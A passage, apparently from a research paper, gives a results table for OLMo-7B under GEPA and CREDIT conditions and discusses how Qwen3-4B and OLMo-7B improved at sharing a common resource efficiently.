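| OLMo-7B, unchanged | 2% | 85% |
| OLMo-7B with GEPA | 24% | 89% |
| OLMo-7B with CREDIT | 29% | 81% |

Qwen3-4B went from never using the resource efficiently to doing so most of the time while staying the same size, so its initial failure did not reflect a fixed limit on its ability to share. OLMo-7B improved less. Under CREDIT, its group benefit was slightly lower than before, but the difference was within the margin of error.
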